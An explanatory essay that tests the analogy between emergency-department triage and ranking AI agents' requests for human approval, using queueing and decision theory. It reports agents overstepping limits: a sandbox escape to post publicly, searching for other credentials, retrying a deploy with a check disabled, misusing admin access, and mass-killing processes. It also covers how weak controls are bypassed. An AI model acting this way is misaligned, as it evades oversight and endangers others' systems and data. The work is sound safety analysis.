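# Where the comparison between clinical triage and AI agents' requests for human help breaks down

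## What does clinical triage assume, and why apply it to AI agents' requests?

Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care when a hospital cannot treat everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, which *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) traces to the sorting of farm produce. Emergency departments now triage on ordinary days as well as in disasters, and most systems in use have five levels.

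People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. Several agents send them questions at once, some far more important than others, and nobody can answer them all immediately. A hospital triage scale could be a good model for ranking these questions if what triage assumes about patients also holds for AI agents.

### Agents, escalations and overseers

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. A program that finds a bug, edits the file, runs the tests and puts the new version online is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to fix the bug is not.

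An escalation is an agent's request that a human decide, approve or clarify something before or while the agent continues. The overseer is the person who answers it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often produces escalations. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, it needs the user's permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder it started in, and it also asks for clarification. Users can switch on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking, so the number of escalations that reach a person depends partly on this setting.

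*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines "escalate" more strictly, as one of six ways a control system can interrupt an agent. To escalate is to hand the decision to a higher authority (a human, an agent with more authority, or an outside approval process) and suspend the agent until the reply arrives. "Pause" and "defer" also hold the agent back, but they end when a condition is met, such as the completion of a security check, and don't require a person to act. In the wider sense of the word, an agent also escalates when it sends a question and keeps working while it waits for the answer.

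Overseers are few and busy, so they have to rank escalations. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents side by side. They typically ran three sessions at a time, and the most anyone had run at once on their own screens was eight. The developers watched for spinners and blinking dots to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but they were the signals developers missed most consistently. One developer called the delay "wasting my agent's time". The interviewees were practised users inside a single organisation, and half were doctoral interns, so their habits may not be typical. But the difficulty hardly depends on their habits, because each developer has several agents to watch.

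*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, models the same difficulty as a queue. Escalations arrive randomly at some average rate, a fixed number of operators answer them, and the expected wait rises steeply as the operators near full occupancy. *SARC* compares that wait with the reversibility window, the time in which someone can undo an action before that becomes harder or more expensive. If the action has already gone ahead, an answer that arrives after the window closes is too late to help. Ranking requests shifts delays to those that can wait, as hospital triage does, but doesn't give the operators more hours.

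### What agents stop for

The best available data on the requests that reach a human overseer comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons Claude Code stopped in 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. The remaining stops were for assorted other reasons.

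Most of these requests can wait, with only some time lost. If nobody picks between two designs for a settings page, the page is finished late. A missing password stops the work but endangers nothing. Requests where a wrong answer does damage are most likely to be among the 11% that ask for approval, although many of those must be trivial too.

In a separate sample, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the service other companies use to build on its models. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved somewhere. Anthropic regards the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The reasons for stopping and the share of irreversible actions describe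 different products, so they cannot be combined to estimate, for example, the share of approval requests that concern something irreversible.

These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. They cover one provider, which sells the agent it studied, over a few months from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. The sample of tool calls over-represents agents that make long runs of small file edits, which people can usually undo, so the irreversible share may well be higher in other kinds of deployment. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may pause at the wrong moments, so a stop does not show that stopping was right. The study does support the conclusion that the mix is very uneven, which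 is when sorting is useful.

### The Emergency Severity Index

The scale most used in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI. Two emergency physicians devised it in 1998, and the nurses' professional body now owns it and sets out its rules in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). A nurse with experience of both emergency care and triage does the rating, working through four questions in order:

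1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level outside the limits for the patient's age? If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the level.

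On the Emergency Severity Index, a patient who has stopped breathing is level 1, and a stable patient who has come for a repeat prescription is level 5. Both levels are rare. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California and found that 0.6% were level 1, 0.8% were level 5 and 61% were level 3, the middle level.

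Staff use the rating to decide who goes first and often where they go. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, staff usually see high-acuity patients within minutes, low-acuity patients often move to a separate fast stream, and level 3 patients wait a long time. The ESI sets no time limits, but other scales do. The Australasian scale allows no wait at level 1 and up to 120 minutes at level 5.

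The nurse rates acuity, which is how urgently a patient needs care. The rating is made on arrival and based on the patient's own condition. Undertriage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is, delays care for someone who is seriously ill. Overtriage, or rating a case as more urgent than it is, uses up beds and staff and, in a queue, delays everyone behind that patient.

### The case for borrowing it

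Aacharya and colleagues take three conditions for triage from Iserson and Moskop: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker briefly assesses each patient, and that worker follows an established plan for setting priorities. Agents' requests can meet all three conditions, the first because an overseer's attention is scarce.

The brief assessment is the part of hospital triage most worth copying for agents' requests. The triage nurse spends two to four minutes with a patient and is usually not the person who will treat them. The nurse judges how soon the patient should be seen, which takes much less work than finding out what is wrong. The same division of labour would suit agents. A duty engineer, or a piece of software, could put an agent's question about the payments system at the top of the list without knowing the answer, and pass it to someone who does.

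*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method from aerospace, car-making and medical devices, to the faults that monitoring software flags in agents. It combines severity, probability and exposure into a risk rating, and sends the two most serious classes of fault to a human reviewer. A monitor catches these faults without the agent asking for help, so the method is related to a scale for ranking agents' requests but isn't one. It is used for the same reason as triage, though. If reviewers give every finding equal time, minor anomalies crowd out critical failures.

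There is some evidence that a sorting layer helps. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that flags which agent needs its user, and tested it on 16 developers, each of whom worked both with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tickets (small pieces of assigned work) for the time spent. The tool also planned the work and kept logs, so the gain can't all be attributed to the flagging, and the developers reported no significant gain in control or in their success at redirecting the agents. Still, even a crude ranking ought to work better than none, because without one, users answer whichever request they happen to notice.

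A scale also gives people a shared shorthand. In the Emergency Nurses Association's example, a triage nurse asks the charge nurse for a bed for a level 1 patient and doesn't need to explain further. Overseers who share a rota could use a similar shorthand for agents' requests. Adapting a clinical scale would also let them draw on more than two decades of studies of how triage ratings go wrong. No scheme invented for agents is old enough to have been studied for that long.

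### Five assumptions

Two invented cases show the assumptions that come with the triage scale. In the first, a 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with chest pain, alert and with normal blood pressure. In the second, an AI agent assigned to cut a company's storage bill finds a database with no recorded use in ninety days. It prepares the deletion command and asks an engineer whether to run it.

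Under the ESI, active chest pain that suggests a heart problem is level 2, or level 1 if the man is unstable and needs immediate intervention. An ECG within ten minutes may help determine which level applies. Someone applying the scale to agents would probably rate the deletion level 2 as well, because nothing has broken yet but a lot could. For that rating to be as useful as it is in a hospital, five things have to be true.

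The case has to wait passively. The man may get worse in his chair, and the nurse can change his level if he does, which is why Aacharya and colleagues call triage a continuous process. But he does not begin his own treatment because the queue is long. The deletion waits in the same way if the software enforces escalation in Tallam's strict sense, so that the command stays unexecuted until the engineer replies. If the agent instead goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, or looks for some other way to save the storage, the engineer faces a quite different situation, even though the request could be worded identically.

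Triage has to rate each case by its own urgency, regardless of how busy the department is. The Emergency Nurses Association is firm about this because practice has drifted. In crowded departments, nurses have tended to rate patients by the beds available, and colleagues have pressed them to downgrade people, a habit the association calls dangerous. The man with chest pain is level 2 whether the department is empty or full. By the same logic, the deletion would get its level from being a deletion, whatever else was in the queue. Yet any engineer would first want to know whether a backup exists and what the agent will do if she doesn't respond, and she can't learn either from the command.

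Clinical triage assumes that later events will show whether the rating was right. Sax and colleagues relied on this when they compared each patient's level with what happened in the department. If a nurse had put the man at level 3 and he was in the cardiac catheterisation unit within the hour, their method would count him as undertriaged. If he was level 2 and used fewer than two kinds of resource, it would count him as overtriaged. By this measure, about a third of all visits were given the wrong level. Patients are treated whatever their first rating was, so the treatment record can show whether the nurse was wrong. But if the engineer refuses the deletion, the database stays, and she may never find out whether anybody needed it.

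Triage assumes either that requesters seldom gain by shading the truth or that staff can check what they say. Patients report their own symptoms, and the ESI takes those reports into account but doesn't rely on them alone. Severe pain counts when clinical observation corroborates it, and a pain score of seven or more out of ten is a reason to consider level 2 but doesn't guarantee it. The handbook's reason is that pain may be out of proportion to injury, not that patients lie, but the rule still acts as a check on their reports. For the man with chest pain, staff also have the heart tracing, which doesn't depend on how he describes his symptoms. Unless the engineer looks at the access logs herself, her only evidence that the database is unused is a message from the system that needs her permission to finish its task.

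Finally, staff have to be able to look at each arrival. The hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied received between 28,000 and 130,000 visits a year. The busiest averaged about 15 an hour, which would occupy roughly one nurse full time at four minutes a patient. A hospital can staff for that and add nurses for the evening rush. An engineer can also easily handle one deletion request, and a developer with three sessions can probably keep up, even allowing for approval fatigue (the decline in an overseer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate). But the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the quickest triage encounter that Aacharya and colleagues describe takes two minutes.

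## What happens when an agent acts instead of waiting?

How long a patient can safely wait depends mostly on the illness. A blocked artery damages the heart at about the same rate whether the waiting room is empty or full. Hospital staff don't choose that rate, though they can slow the damage with drugs and check on the patient while he waits.

People largely choose what happens while an agent's request goes unanswered. Suppose the agent requests approval to delete the unused database. If the software holds the command until the engineer replies, the database is as safe after ten hours as after ten minutes, and the delay only uses a little storage. If the settings let the agent go ahead after ten minutes without a reply, she has ten minutes to stop the deletion.

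Triage and agents' requests for help differ in what happens when nobody responds. If an agent's request goes unanswered, the system may refuse the pending action, let it through, or have the agent do something else. Triage scales set no such default, because a patient who isn't seen remains ill.

### What an agent can do while a request is pending

The simplest agent does nothing until the reply comes, as Tallam's strict definition of escalation requires. The idle time is short for one question but can last a whole night if the user has gone to bed.

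An agent can also leave the disputed action alone and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The storage agent could compress old log files while the engineer decides about the database. Claude Code has settings that work roughly this way, treating silence as a refusal of one action while the rest of the job continues. According to Anthropic's guide to its permission modes, when Claude Code runs from a script with nobody at the keyboard, it now denies by default any action that needs approval, unless the user has arranged another way to approve it. A stricter mode, meant for automated pipelines, denies everything that would otherwise prompt a question and never waits for input, though the agent can still read files and take steps the user approved in advance.

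The weak point is that the agent usually decides what counts as "unaffected". If the storage agent spends the ten minutes drawing up a new backup schedule that leaves out the database, it has assumed the engineer will say yes. If the engineer says no, the agent must also redo the schedule.

A third design treats silence as approval after a fixed time, which is sensible for many requests. If the user doesn't choose between two layouts for a settings page, the agent could build the one it recommends, and the user could switch later. Auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, goes further for such questions. It nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify, unless the user's instructions rely on its asking. For the deletion, though, a timeout would count a busy engineer's silence as consent. The longer the queue, the more actions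 go through unread, which is why *SARC* rejects this default for anything that needs human oversight. It calls escalation with no time limit and no safe default "deferred autonomy".

The agent can also look for another way to reach the same goal. This is the hardest of the four options for an overseer to handle, because the request stays in her queue and she may think the outcome still depends on her.

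### Other routes to the same goal

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes three actions that the automatic reviewer stopped inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and failed, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer denied this and asked the user what to do next.

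The fallback would have made the report available, but to anyone in the world. The agent met an obstacle and chose a substitute with far worse consequences than the original upload. Nobody had refused that upload and no request was pending, so this isn't a case of an agent that stopped waiting for its overseer. But an agent that handles an error message this way might well handle a missing reply the same way.

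In the second case, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors during training jobs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. According to Anthropic, in all three cases Claude then either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

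These accounts come from a post in which Anthropic promotes its own product. Anthropic chose the cases and doesn't say how often such incidents happen, and the damage is an estimate because none of the actions ran. But an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapts similar examples from the company's incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, with the agent trying to help and going further than the user intended.

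OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which the action did go through. During a test, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from outside systems. After about an hour, it found a way out and posted its entry.

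The two sets of instructions conflicted, which makes the choice of GitHub easier to understand but doesn't explain the hour spent getting past a barrier. OpenAI reports that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they hit such limits. They were less persistent and didn't manage to find a way around them.

So the older models behaved well partly because they lacked the ability to do otherwise. An overseer who had learned from those models that a blocked agent waits would have wrongly expected the new one to wait too, and the wording of its requests would not have warned her. In triage, a hospital software update doesn't change how long a patient can safely wait.

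OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks entire sessions and can pause them and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by late July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

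### Enforced and voluntary waiting

An agent's wait is enforced if the software won't carry out the action without an answer, and voluntary if the agent is only following an instruction to wait. The two look the same to the overseer until the agent stops complying.

*SARC* ranks controls from weakest to strongest by where they sit. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest. The code that passes the agent's actions to its tools is stronger, but an agent can bypass it by finding a path it doesn't cover. A check inside the tool is strong because the agent can't get around a tool that won't run. Controls outside the agent's process, such as network rules and account permissions, are the strongest. *SARC* doesn't accept a hard limit that exists only in the prompt.

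Real products mix the two kinds of waiting. A Claude Code user in auto mode can type "wait until I review before deploying", and the automated reviewer will block deployment until the user lifts the condition, even if Claude judges that it has been met. This is mostly enforcement, but the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a stored setting that blocks the action in every mode.

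What happens after a block also depends partly on the software and partly on the agent. The reviewer's denial includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, which Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue". The software enforces the denial of that one command, but whether the agent respects the reason for it is still partly up to the agent. The reviewer also checks most of the agent's later attempts. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. If the session is running unattended, the blocked action still doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

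The reviewer also makes mistakes. In tests of an earlier version, it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The sample is small, and the model behind the reviewer has changed since. Still, a wait that another AI model enforces holds only most of the time, so an overseer shouldn't treat it as equivalent to one that a missing account permission enforces.

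Even strong enforcement usually controls specific actions, while the overseer cares about the outcome. Blocking the command that deletes a database protects the data only if the agent has no other way to remove it. *SARC* therefore requires every action an agent can execute to pass at least one suitable checkpoint. This is a demanding requirement for companies whose agents can write and run their own programs, and probably few of them could show that they meet it.

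### The reversibility window

If an action may go ahead before anyone answers, the overseer has until the end of the action's reversibility window to respond, after which undoing it becomes harder or more expensive. If the expected wait in the queue is longer than the window, asking a human is, in *SARC*'s terms, structurally too slow. The operator then has to add staff, have the agent ask earlier, forbid that kind of action, or refuse by default. Whenever nobody can answer within the window, *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as denied.

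Suppose an agent has written an email to a customer, the mail service can recall a message for 30 seconds after sending, and requests wait ten minutes for an overseer. The wait is twenty times the window. What the overseer can still change when she gets to the request depends on what the agent has been doing in the meantime:

| While the request waits, the agent | State of things at ten minutes | What a "no" still achieves |
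|---|---|---|
| halts | email unsent | stops the email |
| does other work | email unsent | stops the email |
| sends after five minutes of silence | email sent, recall closed for four and a half minutes | nothing, beyond prompting an apology |
| posts the same text on the customer's support page | email unsent, contents already public | stops only the duplicate |

*SARC*'s rule works well for the third row. If an agent sends an email first and asks afterwards, nobody can answer in time, so it shouldn't send. The rule works less well for the first two rows. The 30 seconds for recalling an email start when it is sent, so they don't apply to a draft. A system that gave the overseer 30 seconds and then refused would throw away a message that could have waited ten minutes at no risk.

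*SARC* invites this confusion by using one number for two things. In its main example, an agent wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and refuses it if no decision comes. *SARC* calls the 600 seconds a reversibility window, but the order hasn't gone out, so there is nothing to reverse. The 600 seconds are the manager's deadline for replying, and the company sets it with its lawyers and managers. The deadline should depend on how long a held action can wait before it becomes useless or the delay causes harm or, if the action is already under way, on how long someone can still undo it.

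Designers can also lengthen the window. If the mail system held every message for fifteen minutes before sending it, an overseer whose queue averages ten minutes would usually review it in time. Some requests would still wait more than fifteen minutes, and those emails would go out unread unless the system treated no reply as a refusal. Asking earlier has a drawback too. *SARC* points out that a more sensitive trigger sends more requests to the same people, which lengthens the queue.

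Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects, either. OpenAI quickly closed its model's entry on GitHub, but several other contestants had already seen it and used its method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Here the leak did little harm and arguably some good. If the entry had exposed customer data instead of a training method, closing it quickly would have helped little. When other people can read and copy what an agent posts, it is safest to assume there is almost no time to undo the action.

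### When halting does the damage

Refusal by default is safe if doing nothing is safe. Leaving an email unsent or an order unplaced generally is, though it may not be if the order is for a €50,000 part that a company needs to restart its production line. Doing nothing is a more serious concern when the agent is already partway through a task.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's two million customer records from an old system to a new one. After 1.2 million, it finds records with impossible dates and asks whether to skip them. The shop is still taking 50 orders a minute, and each order goes to whichever system currently holds the customer's record. While the agent waits, both systems are live and neither is complete. After ten minutes, there are 500 more orders that someone may have to reconcile. Halting the migration therefore causes an expected loss that grows with each minute the request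 goes unanswered. *SARC*'s published procedure would make matters worse. The agent replans when an overseer says no, but the whole run ends when time runs out, which would leave this migration only 60% complete.

The same problem arises when an agent controls a live process, such as the cooling in a server room. Suppose it asks whether it may shut down a noisy pump. If nobody answers, the system should leave the pump running and either let the agent keep adjusting the fans or hand control to an ordinary thermostat. Stopping the agent would leave the last settings in force even as the room heats up.

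Both cases depend on the difference between refusing an action and stopping an agent. Tallam's list of interruptions helps here because it includes options beyond yes and no. A control system can narrow what the agent is allowed to do, change the details of an action, or roll back its effects. In the migration, it could let the agent finish the current batch but not start another, or return the moved records to the old system. Somebody has to build these options beforehand, and an untested rollback is itself risky.

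It is even better to ask when stopping would do no harm. The auto mode reviewer checks actions before they run, and Anthropic has it block migrations on live systems by default. A block before the first record moves only delays the start. The agent may still find bad dates halfway through and have to ask about them, but a trial run on a copy of the data would catch many of them first.

Even so, "keep going" is not a safe general default, because shutting things down can itself be the harmful action, as it was in the mass process kill at Anthropic. OpenAI describes a smaller case in which many of its long-running model's searches hung, and the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. In both cases, a pause before the agent's next step would have protected work that was already running.

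Clinical triage mostly avoids this difficulty because the patients in the queue haven't started treatment, and surgeons don't send patients back to the waiting room mid-operation. An overseer's queue can hold both half-finished tasks and tasks that haven't begun, and a scale that rates only the type of action doesn't distinguish between them.

### Patients who don't wait

Many patients, too, give up waiting and leave. Hospitals count them as having left without being seen, which *Reasons and Features of Patients Who Leave the Emergency Department* defines as leaving after registration but before a physician's assessment.

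In the United States, an average of only 2% of emergency patients left unseen in the year to September 2025, and the median visit lasted 162 minutes, according to federal data in Axios' *Americans spend more than 2.5 hours in the ER* (2026). The share can be much higher elsewhere. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* (Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues, 2025) reports 15,473 such departures in 170,536 visits to the Ottawa Hospital between 2022 and 2024, or 9.1%. At the largest adult emergency department in Manitoba, the rate rose from roughly 11% in 2020 to more than 25% in 2025, according to Global News.

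Not everyone who leaves has a trivial complaint. Many have low triage ratings, but some get worse after they leave, and a few die. Healio's *Many who leave emergency rooms without been seen return within a week* (2025) reports that nearly one in five come back within seven days. Candace McNaughton, who led a study of Ontario's records, told The Hospitalist that people who left after 2020 had a 14% higher risk of death or hospital admission within a week than people who left in earlier years. This could mean that leaving has become more dangerous or that sicker people now leave, and it doesn't show how they would have done if they had stayed. In New South Wales, AAP's *Record numbers quit emergency depts without full care* reports that more than 79,000 of 820,009 patients left before completing treatment in the last quarter of 2025, including some who left partway through their care. The rise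 was especially marked among the most urgent cases.

Patients also act while they wait, and a hospital that ignored this would misjudge its queue. But a patient who walks out hasn't performed the procedure he came for. A man with chest pain can go home and take an aspirin, but he can't put a catheter in his own heart, because that takes staff and equipment that only the hospital has.

The agent with the deletion command has everything it needs except permission. Some escalations do resemble a patient's request. For example, an agent that stops because it lacks a password generally can't do the work without one. But an agent that asks for approval can carry out the act anyway if nothing forces it to wait.

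Patients also sometimes act instead of waiting, though seldom in the waiting room. A patient with a bottle of blood thinners at home might call an advice line to ask whether to double his dose, get no answer, and double it. A nurse who calls back an hour later is dealing with a different problem from the one in her notes. Patients and agents therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large, because an agent that asks for approval can normally take the action itself.

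The two cases also differ in who bears the risk and who finds out. A patient who leaves mostly puts himself at risk, and the nurse finds out when she calls his name and he isn't there. If the storage agent goes ahead with the deletion, the colleagues who needed the data lose it, and the request may still appear open on the engineer's screen. She could check the access logs, refuse the deletion and believe the database is safe when the agent has already deleted it.

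## How much depends on an answer, and can each request be scored alone?

Refusing a request doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the database, however dangerous the deletion was. An overseer with limited time needs to know how much her answer would change the outcome, which acuity doesn't measure.

### Stakes and severity

The stakes of an escalation are the difference an answer makes:

stakes = expected loss without an answer − expected loss with an answer

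An expected loss is the average of possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is. Severity, by contrast, is how much damage the proposed action could do if it went wrong.

The stakes of a request can differ greatly from its severity, as two invented examples show. One agent asks to delete a customer database, which would save $40 a month in storage. A wrong deletion could cost the company a million dollars, but the software holds the command until someone replies, so leaving the request unanswered costs at most $40 a month. Another agent is preparing 3,000 invoices and asks whether the listed prices include sales tax. If nobody replies by five o'clock, it will send them using its best guess. If that guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and each wrong invoice costs $10 to correct, leaving the question unanswered costs $9,000 on average. A severity scale would rank the deletion first,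 even though ignoring the invoice question would cost more.

Decision theorists call the worth of an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built it into language-model agents that must choose between asking and acting. For each possible question, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers it might get, and subtracts how well its best action would turn out now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user. In one test, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a small penalty for each question, this agent reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned agent that asked whenever its confidence was low, regardless of how many points were at stake.

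*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to choosing which eye photographs a doctor should read. It scores each photograph by a doctor's probable error minus the algorithm's, and gives doctors the photographs where they have the most to add. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%, while the best division of the work reached about 3.5%. A doctor doesn't need to read a photograph of advanced disease if the algorithm reliably recognises it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that this is the right kind of rule, because for any given model the best division depends on the difference between the model's loss and the human's on each case.

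### One request under two defaults

Suppose an agent asks to install a software update. The update has a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm and otherwise brings a $500 benefit. For now, assume the overseer always answers correctly.

If the agent proceeds when she doesn't answer, the company faces an expected harm of 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000. It gets the benefit of a sound update whether or not she answers, so her answer is worth $2,000. If the agent holds off when she doesn't answer, the harm can't happen, but the company forgoes an expected benefit of 0.98 × $500 = $490, so her answer is worth $490. The wording of the request, the action and its severity are the same in both cases.

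The $1,510 difference between the two figures is the expected net loss from installing the update unchecked. The company could avoid that loss by making refusal the default, which takes none of the overseer's time. High stakes can therefore result from a bad default. Dong and colleagues' formula would give $490 in both cases, because it compares an answer with the best the agent could do without one, which here is to leave the update alone. The stakes of an escalation depend instead on what will actually happen if nobody replies.

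Real overseers sometimes approve harmful actions and refuse sound ones. Suppose the overseer blocks a share *h* of harmful updates and approves a share *s* of sound ones. Her answer is worth 2,000*h* − 490(1 − *s*) dollars if the update would go ahead without it, and 490*s* − 2,000(1 − *h*) dollars if it would not.

| Overseer | Silence means proceed | Silence means refuse |
|---|---|---|
| always right | $2,000 | $490 |
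| blocks 90% of harmful updates, approves 90% of sound ones | $1,751 | $241 |
| blocks 75% of harmful updates, approves 90% of sound ones | $1,451 | −$59 |
| approves everything | $0 | −$1,510 |

If an unanswered request is refused, an overseer who approves 90% of sound updates has to block at least 78% of harmful ones, or the company would do better if she never replied. The accuracy rates in the table are invented, but approval fatigue would push an overseer's accuracy towards the bottom row. Acuity scales have no equivalent of an answer with negative value, though treatment can harm a patient.

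### What a minute of waiting costs

An overseer can judge from the stakes what an immediate answer is worth, but to rank requests she also needs the delay cost, which is the expected loss added by each further minute without an answer. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) defines the cost of a delay as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. Horvitz had already used this measure in emergency medicine. For email, the three researchers sorted messages into classes that lose value at different rates, and weighted each rate by the probability that a message belonged to that class. Their system would interrupt the user only if reading the message earlier was worth more than the interruption cost.

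A request can have high stakes even when delaying the answer costs almost nothing. If the update would be just as useful tomorrow, the answer worth $490 can wait overnight. If the agent will install the update after ten minutes without a reply, and nobody can undo it, delay costs nothing for the first ten minutes and then $2,000 all at once.

When delay does harm at a steady rate, a simple rule can order the queue. The server divides each request's harm per minute of delay by the minutes it takes to handle, and takes the request with the highest result first. This is Smith's rule, from Wayne Smith's 1956 paper. Queueing theorists call it the c-mu rule, where *c* is the harm per minute of delay and *μ* is the number of such requests the server could handle per minute.

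Suppose one request loses $6 for each minute it waits and takes ten minutes to handle, and another loses $2 a minute and takes two. Handling the $6 request first costs $20, because the other waits ten more minutes. Handling the $2 request first costs only $12, because the other waits two more minutes. The quick request should go first despite its lower delay cost, because its delay cost per minute divided by its handling time in minutes is higher (2/2 = 1, compared with 6/10 = 0.6).

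The ESI partly works against doing quick jobs first, because it gives lower priority to patients who need fewer resources. The separate fast stream recovers some of the advantage of doing those jobs early.

*On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) states that the cμ rule gives the lowest expected cost when there is one server, each type of job has a constant delay cost, and the server knows the average handling times. The last condition matters least, because in a wide range of settings a server can start without knowing the handling times, use its running estimates, and add only a bounded amount to the total cost, however long the queue operates.

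The assumption that delay cost is constant is harder to drop. According to *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025), nobody knows the optimal policy when the delay cost changes as a job waits. The usual substitute ranks each job by its current delay cost. It would give the update that installs itself after ten minutes a priority of zero until it was too late to answer. A company could add deadlines to the rule, but it would then lose the original guarantee that the order is the best one.

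### Agents that share one overseer

Smith's rule also takes the requests in the queue as given, but agents can add to the queue or leave it by finding the answer themselves. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. In their running example, a procurement manager has one agent for each purchase. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, but can do some work without it, such as calculating delivered prices. A task is finished when that work is done and the agent knows the requirement.

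In each time period, an agent can search old records for the requirement, do one unit of its other work, or wait. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. If there is a 60% chance that the records hold it, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 14% chance if the first two fail.

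The agent can also submit a question. The manager is available only in some periods, at random, and answers at most one question per period, in any order. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A central controller makes all these choices and tries to minimise the total of a delay cost for each unfinished task in each period and a fee for each search, question and answer.

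Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask for help when it has other work to do. Suppose a period of delay, a question and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records hold the requirement, and one search settles whether they do. If the agent has no other work, their formulas give an expected cost of 3.10 for searching first and 3.30 for asking at once. With one unit of other work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking at once costs 3.55, because the agent can do that work while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay it by a period. The difference in cost is small, but asking at once instead of searching first raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

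The advantage of asking immediately depends on being able to withdraw the question. If an agent had to stop searching once it had asked, the agent with a unit of work would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, it asks immediately and searches only if the manager is busy, which lowers the cost to 3.55. Allowing withdrawal can therefore lower the total cost even when it gives the manager more questions to answer. In wider tests with repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and raised the expected number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings. A company that rewarded agents for asking rarely would sometimes be rewarding the behaviour with the higher total cost.

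### Why no separate score always works

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately and answering the highest-scoring request is always right. The score can use everything about the task itself, how often the overseer is available, and the cost of an answer, but nothing about the other tasks in the queue.

Their proof is an example with three tasks. A, B and C lose 4, 1 and 0.5 for each period of delay. One search would find the answer to A with probability 75% and to B with probability 10%, and no search can find the answer to C. A search costs 0.01, and each question costs 0.05 to submit and another 0.05 to answer. The manager is available in every period, and none of the agents has other work. These are the lowest expected costs for each choice of which task to answer first:

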